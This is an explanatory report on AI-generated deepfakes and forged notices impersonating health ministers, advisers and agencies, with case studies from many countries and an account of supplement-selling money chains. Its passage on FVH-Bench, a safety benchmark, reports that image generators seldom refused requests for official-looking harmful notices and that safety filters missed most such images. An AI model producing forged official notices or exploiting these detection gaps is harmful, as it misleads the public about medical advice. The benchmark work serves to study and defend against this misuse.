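# Impersonation of public health authorities by generative AI and the legal remedies available

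## What does it mean to impersonate a health authority with AI?

Impersonating a health authority with AI means using generative software to create realistic video, sound, images or text that appears to be a message from a public health body, or an official who speaks for one, when neither issued it. Some impersonators want to sell something, often a supplement or an unapproved medicine, and others want to spread a false medical claim. Their best-known tool is the deepfake, which is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. An impersonation can also work without depicting a real person, as in a fake notice that carries an agency's seal.

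A health authority is a public body responsible for the health of a population, such as a health ministry, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the World Health Organization, or an official who speaks for such a body, such as a health minister or a chief medical officer. A doctor in private practice is not a health authority, but most of the research concerns faked doctors and covers officials only marginally. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review of the field, briefly mentions public health officials, alongside clinicians and patients, as people whom generative models can depict giving advice they never gave. Researchers therefore base their beliefs about faked officials largely on inference from faked doctors.

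### Why an authority's word carries weight

People cannot check most medical claims for themselves. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a patient taking a worthless pill for it feels much the same as one taking an effective pill, and has to rely on someone else having run a trial. In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, Malkoç (2026) writes that this reliance is normally reasonable because medical advice is backed by education, licensing and professional accountability, which patients trust instead of checking the advice. Malkoç also argues that audiences are somewhat suspicious of political and commercial messages, but often drop that suspicion when a message appears to have medical authority. This is plausible, but the paper is a viewpoint, and nobody has yet tested its hypotheses. Malkoç acknowledges that the effect varies. Studies find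 that older adults and people with depression are more receptive, and deference to medical authority differs considerably between cultures.

Emergencies also give health officials an authority that a family doctor mostly lacks. When a ministry announces that the tap water is contaminated, the sensible response is to stop drinking it at once and check the claim later, because stopping takes little effort and could prevent harm. Health agencies want people to react this way, and a forger who copies the form of such an announcement can exploit the habit.

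Because a health message carries weight from its source, it can be false in its content or in its attribution. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) insist on checking both whether science supports the claim and whether it really comes from the person named. For example, an AI clone of a chief medical officer urging people to get a flu vaccine is an impersonation even though the advice is sound. A real minister who repeats a falsehood at a press conference is spreading misinformation, but no one is being impersonated.

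### Four forms and their raw material

Re-voiced footage is real video of a person whose lip movements and speech someone has replaced using AI. For example, a paid social media advertisement bought from abroad might show real footage of a serving health minister, altered so that the minister recommends an unapproved blood-pressure pill. The forger needs a clear recording of the person speaking. These are easy to find for officials, whose job requires them to appear in public and whose ministries post recordings of their press conferences and parliamentary answers. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* covers an investigation in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found hundreds of videos, all made from authentic footage. The clips of one public health professor, David Taylor-Robinson, came from a Public Health England conference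 and a parliamentary hearing.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. For example, a pharmacist could receive a telephone call in the chief medical officer's voice about a drug recall that does not exist. Making a clone takes a few seconds of recorded speech, according to Medical Economics (2026), a trade magazine for doctors. Malkoç cites perceptual studies in which listeners correctly identified cloned voices only about 60% of the time, and heard the clone as identical to the real voice in about 80% of trials. A clone of an official might deceive listeners more often, since most citizens know a minister's voice only from the news and a telephone call offers no picture to inspect.

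An invented expert is an AI-generated doctor or official who does not exist. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes a talking avatar on TikTok that posed as a doctor, praised a natural extract as better than the drug Ozempic and sent viewers to an Amazon page. Making such an avatar requires no recording of any particular person. Baydili and colleagues note that someone impersonating a real clinician appropriates existing authority, while someone inventing a clinician has to construct it. They call the apparent credibility that either method produces "synthetic authority". Because an invented expert does not have a real person's face, nobody can complain that theirs was stolen, which affects the legal remedies available.

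Forged agency material consists of fake notices, web pages or advertisements that carry an agency's name, logo or seal, with or without an official's face. One example would be a letter on ministry letterhead declaring a batch of vaccine contaminated. The forger needs only the agency's public graphics, which agencies print on their leaflets so that people will recognise them. Forgers could already do this with ordinary design software, but generative AI has reduced the skill and time required.

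### Fake notices and FVH-Bench

Image generators used to garble text, which made them poor tools for forging a notice. Newer ones render whole pages cleanly, and *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether they will produce harmful pages on request. FVH stands for functional visual harm, meaning harm that comes from what an image enables, regardless of what it depicts. A filter for nudity or gore would not catch a page of text under a government seal.

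Language models drafted the benchmark's 669 requests, and each was included only if at least four of five human reviewers agreed that its harmful purpose was clear and its category was correct. One of the five categories is authority mimicry, which uses apparent institutional or professional authority to make misleading information more credible. Zhu and colleagues gave the requests to 11 generators from companies including OpenAI, Google and ByteDance. The generators refused 2.45% of requests on average, or about 16 each. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 36, and Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest, at three. Three AI judges then scored how fully each finished image achieved its harmful purpose, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.46, and human raters who scored a sample of 300 images agreed closely with the judges. Although GPT Image 2 refused most often, the images it did produce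 scored highest, at 4.93.

One published example is an official-looking notice of water contamination, with a masthead, an emergency label, a seal, a signature, a district map and instructions to the public. The national health authority on it is fictional, so the example shows that a leading generator will produce this kind of document, but not whether it will do so when a user asks for a real agency's name and seal, which a company might block separately. Zhu and colleagues do not give a refusal rate for public health notices alone; the 2.45% covers everything from chemical hazards to investment fraud. However, authority mimicry was one of the two most common categories, so routine refusals of such requests would have raised the overall rate. They also caution that their requests do not mirror what people really ask for, and that they measured how useful the outputs appeared for causing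 harm, not whether harm occurred.

Filters applied after generation also did badly. Five existing safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 harmful images, depending on the detector and on whether it received the request as well as the image. The paper's own method checks separately for the authority cue, the problematic claim and the link between them. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it caught 90.8%, with no false alarms on 200 harmless images. However, it flags a notice only if the visible content is misleading, dangerous, abusive or inconsistent with itself, and it makes no assumption about whether the institution issued the notice. A forged notice with calm and plausible wording, such as one saying that a vaccination clinic has moved to another town, would probably pass, and somebody would have to ask the agency to catch it.

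### Hard examples

Impersonating a health authority with AI means using AI to make or alter material so that an ordinary viewer would take it for a statement by the authority, when the authority never made that statement. Most of the difficult cases depend on what the viewer would think.

A former health minister cannot speak for the ministry, but many viewers will not know that the minister has left office, and old footage still shows the minister behind the ministry's lectern. A deepfake that states or implies that the person is still in office meets the definition of impersonating a health authority. If the caption reads "former minister" and the setting is a living room, it is a deepfake of a prominent private citizen. Full Fact's collection included Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England. Axios' *Deepfakes could supercharge health care's misinformation problem* (2023)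 invited readers to imagine a fake Anthony Fauci telling people not to get vaccinated, when Fauci had already left the US government.

Advisers who hold no government office, such as professors on a vaccine committee, speak for themselves unless a government puts them on its platform, as several governments did during the Covid-19 pandemic. A fake in which such a professor announces the new national vaccination schedule impersonates the government, but one in which the professor recommends a probiotic impersonates the professor.

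Hospitals treat patients and are not generally responsible for a population, so a forged hospital poster does not count as impersonating a public health authority. It can still be dangerous. One FVH-Bench image is a hospital-style poster that offers a home regimen as a replacement for cancer treatment. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) also notes that the fakes "aren't limited to people" and goes on to discuss health systems. The distinction is harder to apply in England, where the same NHS logo appears on hospital letters and national vaccination campaigns, so a forger who copies it for one also gains the credibility of the other.

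An invented "ministry doctor" falls within the definition because the ministry is real, even though the doctor does not imitate a real person. Without the ministry, the doctor would be an invented expert with no official standing. The agency in the FVH-Bench water notice is itself fictional. The notice therefore impersonates no existing body, but a reader who could not name the country's health agencies would have no reason to doubt it. It is best to treat the notice as the institutional equivalent of an invented expert.

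An old, genuine clip reposted as new does not meet the first part of the definition because nobody fabricated anything, and rules on synthetic media do not cover it. In early 2020, for example, several health officials advised the public against wearing masks. A clip of that advice posted during a later outbreak would mislead people about what the authority now recommends. The harm may equal that of a deepfake, and a careful viewer who checks whether the footage is authentic will find that it is.

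Whether AI played any part can be hard to prove. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 Full Fact articles that raised the possibility of AI. In 33, the fact-checkers were unequivocal that AI was involved, and in 13 more, they were almost certain. In the other 66, they used weaker language or made no assessment.

Labelled satire discloses its use of AI and should not fool anyone. Zhu and colleagues build an exception into their detection method for images that clearly refute, satirise or critically frame the claim, although an educational or research framing alone does not qualify. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, takes a similar position in its principles on deepfakes. It wants a ban on AI content that uses a physician's identity without consent, falsely conveys the physician's endorsement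 and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient, and it counts the lack of a clear disclosure as evidence of deception. However, anyone can crop out a label and repost the clip. The workable answer is to judge each copy as it circulates, so that the original remains satire and the cropped version is an impersonation by whoever cropped it.

### Selling a product and spreading a claim

*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sorts fakes of doctors by use. *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026) summarises these uses, which range from product endorsement and disinformation to engagement farming (collecting views and followers for their own value) and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or personal data). Fakes of officials can easily be used in the same ways. A faked ministry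 is, if anything, a better cover for phishing than a faked doctor, since people expect a ministry to ask for their insurance number.

Other writers classify these impersonations differently. Baydili and colleagues sort deceptions by what is faked, because a false claim, a fabricated scan and a stolen identity each need a different check. Malkoç reserves the term "embodied authority transfer" for the hijacking of a real clinician's face and voice, so invented experts have no obvious place in that scheme. *Artificial intelligence-generated deepfakes in healthcare and biomedical research* (2025) counts written social media posts under an expert's name along with video and audio. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* considers deepfakes aimed at clinicians, who then unknowingly spread the falsehood; a forged agency alert that reached hospital staff would work in the same way. None of these schemes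 shows how common each type is. Baydili and colleagues say that the literature on doctor deepfakes, including Athni's article, documents the phenomenon but does not measure its prevalence.

The most useful distinction for officials is between fakes that sell a product and fakes that spread a false claim. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues follow a common academic usage in which disinformation is a knowing falsehood, most often spread for political or social effect, while scams, hoaxes and clickbait serve financial reward or some other gratification. A seller must at some point show the viewer a product, a price and a way to pay, and each of these leaves a trace. The imaginary Fauci video has no checkout page because its maker only needs people to believe it.

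The two still overlap. In the test case, the minister's advertisement is plainly a sale, but it relies on false claims that the pill works and that the minister vouches for it, and those claims harm a patient who gives up effective medication far more than the price does. Combining the two can also be a way of doing business. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages that share supposed health advice in English and Spanish. Together they have more than 81.5 million followers, though presumably fewer individual people, since one person can follow several accounts. Their posts included claims that fruit can starve cancer and that mRNA vaccines cause "turbo cancers", and the accounts also promoted supplements and guides. A post about vaccines may sell nothing itself but attract the people who later buy the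 supplements. Where that happens, how the maker earns money is a better basis for classification than the wording of any single post, and it also determines whether advertising and medicines law can apply.

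## Which officials and agencies have been impersonated, and for what purpose?

Most documented fakes of health officials sell something, usually a remedy for a chronic condition such as high blood pressure, diabetes or joint pain. A few announce a fictitious government measure, and several combine a sales pitch with a false claim about vaccines.

The closest real counterpart to the test case occurred in Jamaica in March 2026, when a video on Facebook and other platforms appeared to show the country's health minister promoting a blood-pressure pill. According to The Gleaner's *Health Ministry warns public over fake blood pressure pill video* (2026), the video also used the image of one of the newspaper's senior reporters. The health ministry called it "fake and clearly AI-generated" and asked people not to share it, click its links or try to buy the pill. The newspaper did not report who was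 selling the pill or whether anyone had paid Facebook to show the video.

### Officials in office

In 2025, a deepfake of Theresa Tam, Canada's chief public health officer since 2017, spread on Instagram. *Deepfake video spouting COVID vaccine lies is a product plug* (Williams, 2025), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, traced the footage to a live interview Tam gave the broadcaster CBC in March 2021. Her position on the screen and a kink in her hair are the same in both videos. In the real interview, Tam said the Covid-19 vaccines were very effective at preventing serious illness. In the re-voiced one, she appears to say that autopsies of vaccinated people found rubbery clots like long white worms, and that almost all of these people had died of heart attacks, strokes or sudden cardiac arrest.

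Longer versions on YouTube and elsewhere go on to promote a preparation that supposedly dissolves clots and cleans the veins of the effects of vaccination. Whoever made the full video was probably trying to sell this product, but the Instagram version leaves it out, so people who saw only that clip received anti-vaccine disinformation in the name of the country's most senior public health official.

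The forger had replaced the CBC presenter with an unnamed one, removed the network's logo and added a news ticker. A researcher at Deakin University told Williams that the ticker's headlines were in Italian, which suggests that the forger had reused material from a campaign aimed at Italians. The Public Health Agency of Canada confirmed that the video was fake and advised people to use the platforms' reporting buttons. Canadians were still seeing similar advertisements more than a year later. Pelley (2026) reported in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* that fakes of prominent Canadian doctors were costing patients money and that there was still no clear way to have the videos removed.

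Teodoro Herbosa, the Philippine health secretary, has had to disown more impersonations than any other official whose case is on record. He took office in June 2023, and he still held the post in May 2026, when Amor (2026), in *Leachon slams alleged Herbosa promo video*, reported on a video that presented him as a possible candidate for the senate. The problem was familiar to him from the start. In 2023 he said that he would have the country's Food and Drug Administration work with the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) against sellers who used celebrities' pictures to advertise unregistered medicines. The news report *DOH wants to stop scammers using celeb images for illegal med promotions* quotes him as saying that scammers had already used photographs of many of his doctor friends. (DOH is the Department of Health.)

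Scammers soon used his own picture. In November, probably of the same year, the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files examined a Facebook link that showed his photograph beside a claim that the department had found the main cause of osteoarthritis. The link led to a site called FDASHOP.ONLINE, which used the drug regulator's initials and required personal details to order a product named Grandsure Gold. The department disowned the advertisement and promised to investigate it with the regulator. VERA Files does not mention AI, which was not needed to combine a photograph with a caption.

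Videos followed in 2024. Daily Tribune's *DOH warns public vs false video using name of health chief* (2024) reported in April that the department had warned of a "maliciously edited" video of a purported interview with Herbosa and might press criminal charges. A month later the department issued an almost identical warning. By then, according to *DOH warns public about fake video of Herbosa circulating online* (2024), the video was no longer on the page that first carried it. Neither report mentions AI.

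Two days after the second warning, state television described a video of Herbosa as a deepfake. In the video, covered in *Deepfake video ni DOH Sec. Herbosa, kumakalat sa social media* (Talacay, 2024), he appeared to endorse a natural treatment for kidney and bone diseases. One member of the public who watched it for the programme thought the voice was really similar, while another distrusted the mouth movements. Albert Domingo, an assistant health secretary, said the department was going to the NBI's cybercrime division and the national police because the fakes kept recurring. The department had also written to Meta, Facebook's owner, through a direct channel available to it as a large government agency, and Domingo said Meta was moving fast. If this was the video from the earlier warning, copies had stayed online after the original post was gone.

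Other impostors used Herbosa's name with no reported use of AI. ABS-CBN's *DOH warns public vs email posing as Sec. Herbosa* covers a fake email account. In January 2025 the department warned of a Facebook page that used photographs of Herbosa and other officials to endorse products, and of text messages in his name that asked for cash transfers (Sampang, 2025, *Philippine health department warns public about fake page misusing health officials' photos*). The department asked the Philippine communications ministry to have the page removed. It also said that it forbids its staff to support private interests, so a viewer who knows that rule can dismiss any product endorsement by Herbosa. None of these reports names a suspect or mentions a charge.

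In June 2025, a video appeared to show a Malaysian deputy health minister, Lukanisman Awang Sauni, promoting a diabetes product. The health ministry said that he had never endorsed it and that his image was AI-generated, according to The Star's *Is a deputy minister promoting a health product for diabetes patients?* (2025). The ministry told people to use only registered products and to report unregistered ones to its pharmacy services programme. About two weeks later, the newspaper asked the same question about a secretary-general, the most senior civil servant in a Malaysian ministry, in *Is a ministry's secretary-general promoting a health product for diabetes patients?* (2025).

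In a 73-second Nigerian fake from August 2025, the serving health minister, Ali Pate, appears to announce, without personally recommending it, a "revolutionary drug" that would save everyone from diabetes and reach homes free of charge. Chibundu (2025), in *Health ministry debunks AI video claiming free nationwide diabetes treatment*, found that the video uses a doctored image of a well-known television presenter to introduce the story and describe crowds besieging pharmacies. The opening seconds come from a 2024 clip of Lagos residents scrambling for bread. The presenter's eyes and mouth do not line up, which Chibundu took as a sign of AI.

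This forgery depends on Pate's office in a way that an ordinary endorsement does not, because only a serving minister can launch a national programme. Its purpose is less certain. The ministry warned against posts that ask for comments or personal details in exchange for medical products, which suggests that the maker wanted the names and telephone numbers of people with diabetes. The ministry said it was working with the police, the drug regulator and the broadcasting commission to trace the source.

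### Former ministers and officials

In June 2024, a deepfake advertisement on Facebook showed Ayesha Verrall, a Labour member of New Zealand's parliament, saying that doctors "are killing your heart" and that she had suffered from high blood pressure for over 15 years. Verrall had been Covid-19 response minister and then health minister in the government that lost power in 2023. Williams (2024), in *Deepfake of NZ politician Ayesha Verrall used in scam ads*, found that the advertisement's link opened an imitation of the Google home page.

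The fake was poor. Verrall's mouth did not match the words, and the synthetic voice said "dot" at the end of sentences. The script said she was diagnosed at 50, although she was 45, and living with the condition for 15 years after that would have made her 65. The accompanying text called her "he". The seller had probably put a new face and name on a script written for a man, and nobody in New Zealand had checked the result.

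Because Verrall was out of government, a Labour spokesman issued the denial, and the health ministry had no statement of its own to defend. In the video she gives her name but claims no office, so it impersonates a health authority only if viewers still thought of her as the minister. Many may have, since the election that removed her party from power was only eight months earlier. The advertisement is otherwise very close to the test case in its medium, product and sales method.

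Terawan Agus Putranto, Indonesia's health minister from October 2019 to December 2020, appeared in a 15-second advertisement on X for a milk product called Ovisure Gold in June, probably in 2024. He seems to promise that joint pain will disappear within weeks and never return. *Video of former Indonesian minister promoting health product is manipulated*, by Annie Lab, a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, traced the images to an October 2019 television report. In that report, Terawan says farewell to the staff of an army hospital, hours before he became minister, and urges them to keep serving patients despite criticism.

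Annie Lab based its case that the voice was fake on the audio and video rather than on a denial. In the original recording, Terawan's voice echoes through the hall's loudspeakers, but the advertisement has no background noise. The new speech also continues without a break where the picture jumps. Loccus.ai, a commercial voice detector, rated the sound as very likely cloned. Such detectors make mistakes, but the original recording is conclusive here because Terawan mentions no product in it. The advertisement led to a form that asked for a name, address and mobile number.

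Terawan was a plausible person to impersonate. Indonesia's medical association expelled him in 2022 for serious ethical misconduct, after he had introduced a "brainwash therapy" that he claimed could cure stroke patients and promoted an experimental Covid-19 vaccine of his own. Indonesian fact-checkers have debunked deepfakes in which he promotes treatments for hypertension, diabetes and prostatitis, as well as the one for joint pain. Endorsing a product would be out of character for most officials, but it was close to Terawan's reputation, which probably made the fakes harder to recognise.

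Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases until the end of 2022, was impersonated in a 2025 TikTok video advertising a prostate supplement. The video opened with a question about a husband's impotence, according to Mint's *Nuclear-powered AI, OpenAI's collab with countries and more AI news* (2025), which cites the news agency AFP. In 2023, Axios had described a hypothetical fake video of Fauci that would turn people against vaccines. The British fakes of Duncan Selbie, formerly of Public Health England, also impersonated someone who had left office. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) describes the investigation that found them.

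### Advisers and independent experts

In June 2025, a video appeared to show Salim Abdool Karim, the epidemiologist who directs the South African AIDS research centre Caprisa, calling everyone who had received a Covid-19 vaccine "a walking corpse". He had chaired the health minister's advisory committee on Covid-19 in the first year of the pandemic, but by then he held no government post. Africa Check's *Ai-Generated Video Falsely Portrays Well-Known Health Expert Criticising Covid-19 Vaccines* used an image search to trace the footage to an interview that the public broadcaster SABC had posted on YouTube that February, in which he discussed what American funding cuts meant for South African charities. The SABC presenter who seems to question him in the fake also confirmed that it was false.

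Africa Check treats the video as an attempt to spread misinformation and does not mention a product. Daily Maverick's *Deepfake AI video of renowned Prof Salim Abdool Karim* describes the rest of the video, in which the deepfake urges viewers to "cleanse" their blood vessels with a remedy for clots. Both accounts are accurate, but the difference shows how easily a sales video can be recorded as propaganda.

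His script and Tam's both advertise a formula that "dissolves all types of clots". Both take the form of a television interview that tells an alarming story about vaccines and then offers a cure for the damage. Fact-checkers in Australia and South Africa addressed them within weeks of each other. One seller may have made both, or several may have worked from a shared script. The anti-vaccine claim helps sell the product, because a viewer who believes that the vaccine has clogged their arteries has a reason to buy something that clears them.

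It was at least the third time this seller had used Abdool Karim's likeness. Posters with his photograph came first, followed by a video around September 2024. Abdool Karim hired investigators, who linked the scheme to a Tanzanian company with a warehouse in Midrand, near Johannesburg. As they closed in, the operation shut down and disappeared, but a few weeks later another advertisement appeared, seemingly from the same group. He considered an injunction but did not know whom to name in it. He told Daily Maverick that after each advertisement he received up to 20 emails from people who wanted to buy the medicine or reported side effects from it.

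South Africa's health department said that people were ordering the product by post, and that it did not work or made them feel sicker. The minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, condemned the "charlatans" behind it, and the department promised to pursue them. Although the video impersonated Abdool Karim, who does not speak for the department, it contradicted the department's advice on vaccines, which gave the department a reason to respond.

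Another of the rare reports of harm in these cases comes from New Zealand. Rinki Murphy is a diabetes specialist at Health NZ, the national health service, and teaches at the University of Auckland. After fake videos of her appeared on Facebook around an Anzac weekend, in late April, people contacted her to say that they had stopped taking their diabetes medication and sent money for alternative products because they thought she had recommended it. She works for a health authority but is not its spokesperson, so the videos are a borderline case under the definition. Neither she nor Abdool Karim says how many patients were harmed.

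Zhang Wenhong, an infectious disease doctor, led Shanghai's team of Covid-19 treatment experts and became one of China's best-known public voices on the epidemic, though he was an adviser rather than a minister or agency head. In late 2024, videos on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, appeared to show him promoting protein bars. Deng reported in *WeChat targets deepfake celebrity scams in latest crackdown* that an account named "Banhua 234" had uploaded them, and that Zhang told the state broadcaster CCTV that the man in them was not him. WeChat announced that it had deleted 532 pieces of such content and closed 209 accounts. Those totals cover fakes of many well-known people, including the Hong Kong actor Raymond Wong, so they do not show how many videos used Zhang. Acting against accounts as well as individual videos goes further than Facebook or X is reported to have gone in any of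 the cases above.

In a similar case in Taiwan, a November 2024 video framed as a news report on a "medical scandal" appeared to show Chang Shan-chwen selling a product that would take ten kilograms off a person in a week. Chang, a vice-president of National Taiwan University, had convened the expert panel that advised the government's Covid-19 command centre. The Taiwan FactCheck Center (2024) noticed that his mouth warped whenever his hand passed near it. Using Facebook's transparency tools, the centre found that all the managers of the page behind the video were outside Taiwan. The page had run 28 versions of the advertisement on Facebook and Instagram between 29 November and the centre's report on 2 December. Chen, in *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, adds that scammers have repeatedly impersonated other senior Taiwanese doctors, including the superintendent of Taipei Veterans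 General Hospital.

In the Philippines, sellers have used a critic of the health department as well as its head. Tony Leachon, a public health expert, attacked the video that promoted Herbosa for the senate. A fake advertisement for a prostatitis cure shows Leachon claiming to have invented the cure for malaria. The title of VERA Files' fact-check, *Another deepfake of Dr. Tony Leachon used to sell prostatitis cure*, indicates that this deepfake was not the first. The choice of both men suggests that sellers want a recognisable medical face and care little which side of a policy dispute the person is on.

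### False announcements and borrowed logos

Forgers can also claim an agency's authority without showing an official. In October 2025, several Facebook videos with invented newscasters falsely reported that the Philippine government had placed some areas under temporary lockdown because of a deadly flu outbreak. VERA Files' *AI videos spreading FAKE lockdown announcement, NO flu outbreak in PH* (2025) identified the videos as AI-generated by the logo in the corner, which belonged to Veo, Google's video generator. One caption, headed "TEMPORARY LOCKDOWN ADVISORY", told people to stay calm and follow their local governments' orders, as a real notice would.

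Three Facebook pages published the videos, which together drew about 738,000 views and 6,160 shares. One page dated from 2018. Another was created five days before the first video appeared, and its name included *walang pasok* ("no classes"), a phrase Filipinos look for when storms close schools. The videos linked to a website that supposedly listed the places under quarantine. VERA Files calls the link suspicious but does not say what the site did with its visitors. The makers may have wanted advertising income, personal data or an audience.

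Herbosa had said in an interview on 17 October, two days before the earliest of the videos, that no lockdown was needed. The department counted 6,457 flu-like illnesses between 28 September and 11 October, down from 10,740 in the previous two weeks. However, Japan had recently declared a flu outbreak, so anyone who had seen that news had some reason to believe the videos.

Hong Kong's Department of Health has disowned advertisements that carry its logo. In December 2024 it warned that social media advertisements falsely said the government offered medical insurance for the elderly, according to the government notice *Fake insurance ad alert issued* (2024). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported a separate alert about free insurance for people aged 55 or over. The department referred both cases to the police and urged anyone who had given the advertisers personal information to contact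 the police. Neither notice mentions AI, which is not needed to copy a logo.

Some advertisements combine a logo with a deepfake. VERA Files examined one for Vascuhealth, a heart product, that bore the logos of the Philippine health department and the drug regulator, although the regulator had not registered the product. The seller had cloned the voice of a doctor named Ong and laid it over his 2023 video blog about how patients who cannot afford a doctor might recover. The advertisement also used AI-altered footage from the Philippine office of the World Health Organization (WHO) to show a supposed patient praising the product. The logos implied that the state had approved the pill, which Ong's endorsement alone could not have done. VERA Files' *Impostor page uses AI-edited video of Charo Santos to promote eye supplement* reports that another seller set up a page in the name of an eye department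 at the Philippine General Hospital and posted an AI-edited endorsement by Santos, a television presenter. The hospital is not a public health authority, but the seller likewise combined an institution's identity with a deepfake.

The WHO also became a target during the hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship *Hondius* in May 2026. *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026), a monthly brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), describes a false claim that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had said the outbreak would be used as a pretext to vaccinate children. EDMO does not say whether the claim came with a video or involved AI, and the quotation could have been made up without either. The claim that the outbreak was staged was among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month, so the quotation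 reached people who were already hearing that health officials were lying.

During the same outbreak, someone forged a laboratory report on hantavirus in the name of Luigi Sacco Hospital in Milan. The hospital was testing suspected cases, and 9colonne's *Italy on alert over possible hantavirus cases* reported that its real tests on a British tourist and a travelling companion were negative. Although Sacco is a hospital, a laboratory that tests contacts during an outbreak does part of a health authority's work, and readers would take its results as official. AI use is at most suspected, because a forger could have produced a page of headings and numbers with a word processor.

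### The cases compared

The table groups people by the position they held when the fake appeared. "AI not reported" means that the fact-checker or agency did not mention AI, though the forger may still have used it.

| Person or body | Date | Purpose | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health minister, Jamaica (in office) | March 2026 | Sell a blood-pressure pill | Deepfake video, also using a reporter's image | Ministry issued a warning |
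| Theresa Tam, Canada (in office) | 2025 | False vaccine warning leading to a clot remedy | Re-voiced 2021 interview | Agency confirmed the fake |
| Teodoro Herbosa, Philippines (in office) | April–May 2024 | Promote a natural treatment (May video) | Edited videos; state television called the May one a deepfake | Department went to investigators, police and Meta |
| Herbosa and other officials | January 2025 | Endorse products; obtain cash | Facebook page with photographs; text messages; AI not reported | Department sought the page's removal |
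| Lukanisman Awang Sauni, Malaysia (deputy minister, in office) | June 2025 | Sell a diabetes product | AI-generated video | Ministry issued a warning |
| Ali Pate, Nigeria (in office) | August 2025 | False promise of a free diabetes drug | Doctored clips in a fake news report | Ministry, police and regulators sought the source |
| Ayesha Verrall, New Zealand (former minister) | June 2024 | Sell a hypertension treatment | Deepfake advertisement on Facebook | Her party issued a denial |
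| Terawan Agus Putranto, Indonesia (former minister) | June, probably 2024 | Sell a milk product for joint pain | Re-voiced 2019 speech, advertised on X | Fact-checkers found the original |
| Anthony Fauci, United States (former official) | By May 2025 | Sell a prostate supplement | Deepfake on TikTok | AFP exposed it |
| Salim Abdool Karim, South Africa (independent expert) | June 2025, after earlier fakes | False vaccine claims leading to a heart remedy | Re-voiced television interview | Investigators lost track of the seller |
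| Zhang Wenhong, China (adviser) | Late 2024 | Sell protein bars | Deepfake videos on WeChat | Zhang denied it; WeChat closed 209 accounts in a wider crackdown |
| Chang Shan-chwen, Taiwan (former adviser) | November 2024 | Sell a weight-loss product | Deepfake news report in 28 advertisements | Fact-checkers found that the page's managers were abroad |
| Rinki Murphy, New Zealand (health service specialist) | Late April, year not given | Sell diabetes products | Fake videos on Facebook and elsewhere | Health NZ issued a warning; some patients had stopped medication |
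| Philippine government | October 2025 | False flu lockdown; motive unknown | AI-generated newscasters | Fact-checkers identified Veo's logo |
| Hong Kong Department of Health | December 2024 and a separate alert | False offer of insurance, probably to collect personal data | Advertisements with its logo; AI not reported | Department went to the police |
| WHO director-general | May 2026 | False claim about vaccinating children | Invented quotation; AI not reported | Fact-checkers rejected it |
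| Luigi Sacco Hospital, Italy | 2026 | False hantavirus report | Forged laboratory document; AI use not established | Hospital's real tests on two travellers were negative |

The table lists cases that fact-checkers, journalists and health agencies found, so it does not measure how common impersonation is. The Philippines appears often partly because its health department publishes frequent warnings and VERA Files checks viral posts in partnership with Facebook. The table has no cases from Germany, Scandinavia, South Korea, Japan or Singapore, but sellers may have impersonated officials there too.

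The 32 organisations that contributed to EDMO's brief published 1,558 fact-checks in May 2026, of which 175, or 11%, concerned material made or altered with AI. The share was three percentage points lower than in April. EDMO does not count health officials separately, so its figures do not show how often they are impersonated. The figures also cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine, and a fake that millions of people saw counts as much as one that hardly anyone noticed. Private messages are even harder to count, because a cloned voice on a telephone call usually leaves no public copy for a fact-checker to find.

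## Who makes money from the fakes, and why do they stay online?

Reports of faked health ministers usually don't trace who is behind the link in the video. The newspaper that covered the Jamaican minister's fake endorsement, for instance, did not identify who was selling the blood-pressure pill. Journalists have followed the money further in fakes of doctors, academics and one former official, where it takes a fairly consistent route. The video sends viewers to a shop, and the shop's owner and often the person who posted the video earn money when someone buys. When the video is a paid advertisement, the platform also earns money, whether or not anyone buys the product.

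### From a conference speech to a supplement shop

Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025), the investigation that found the videos of Duncan Selbie, is the fullest account of such a chain. It began when a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, on 11 August 2025 to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. An account called @better_healthy_life had taken his talk on the north-south health divide, given at a Public Health England conference, and re-voiced it so that he seemed to be explaining "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which a woman who is too hot at night sticks one leg out of the bed. The account also carried eight videos in which Selbie, the agency's former chief executive, appeared to talk about menopause. The footage seems to come from a speech he gave at the same conference.

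At the end of the thermometer leg video, the fake professor recommends a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplements company, and points viewers to a link in the account's profile. Wellness Nest uses affiliate marketing, paying outsiders a commission for sales made through their links. Affiliate links usually contain a code identifying who earns the commission. Some of the links Full Fact found on accounts posting deepfakes contained "?ref=" and a code, but Full Fact could not establish that they belonged to a formal affiliate programme.

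Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. In July, after the French newspaper 20 Minutes reported similar deepfakes of prominent French people, the company had written that it never used AI-generated content, that its rules forbade misleading claims, and that a small team could not monitor affiliates around the world. Full Fact asked whether the links had produced any sales and whether the company had dropped any affiliate for posting deepfakes, but got no answer. If the codes are the company's own, its sales records would show who collected the commission.

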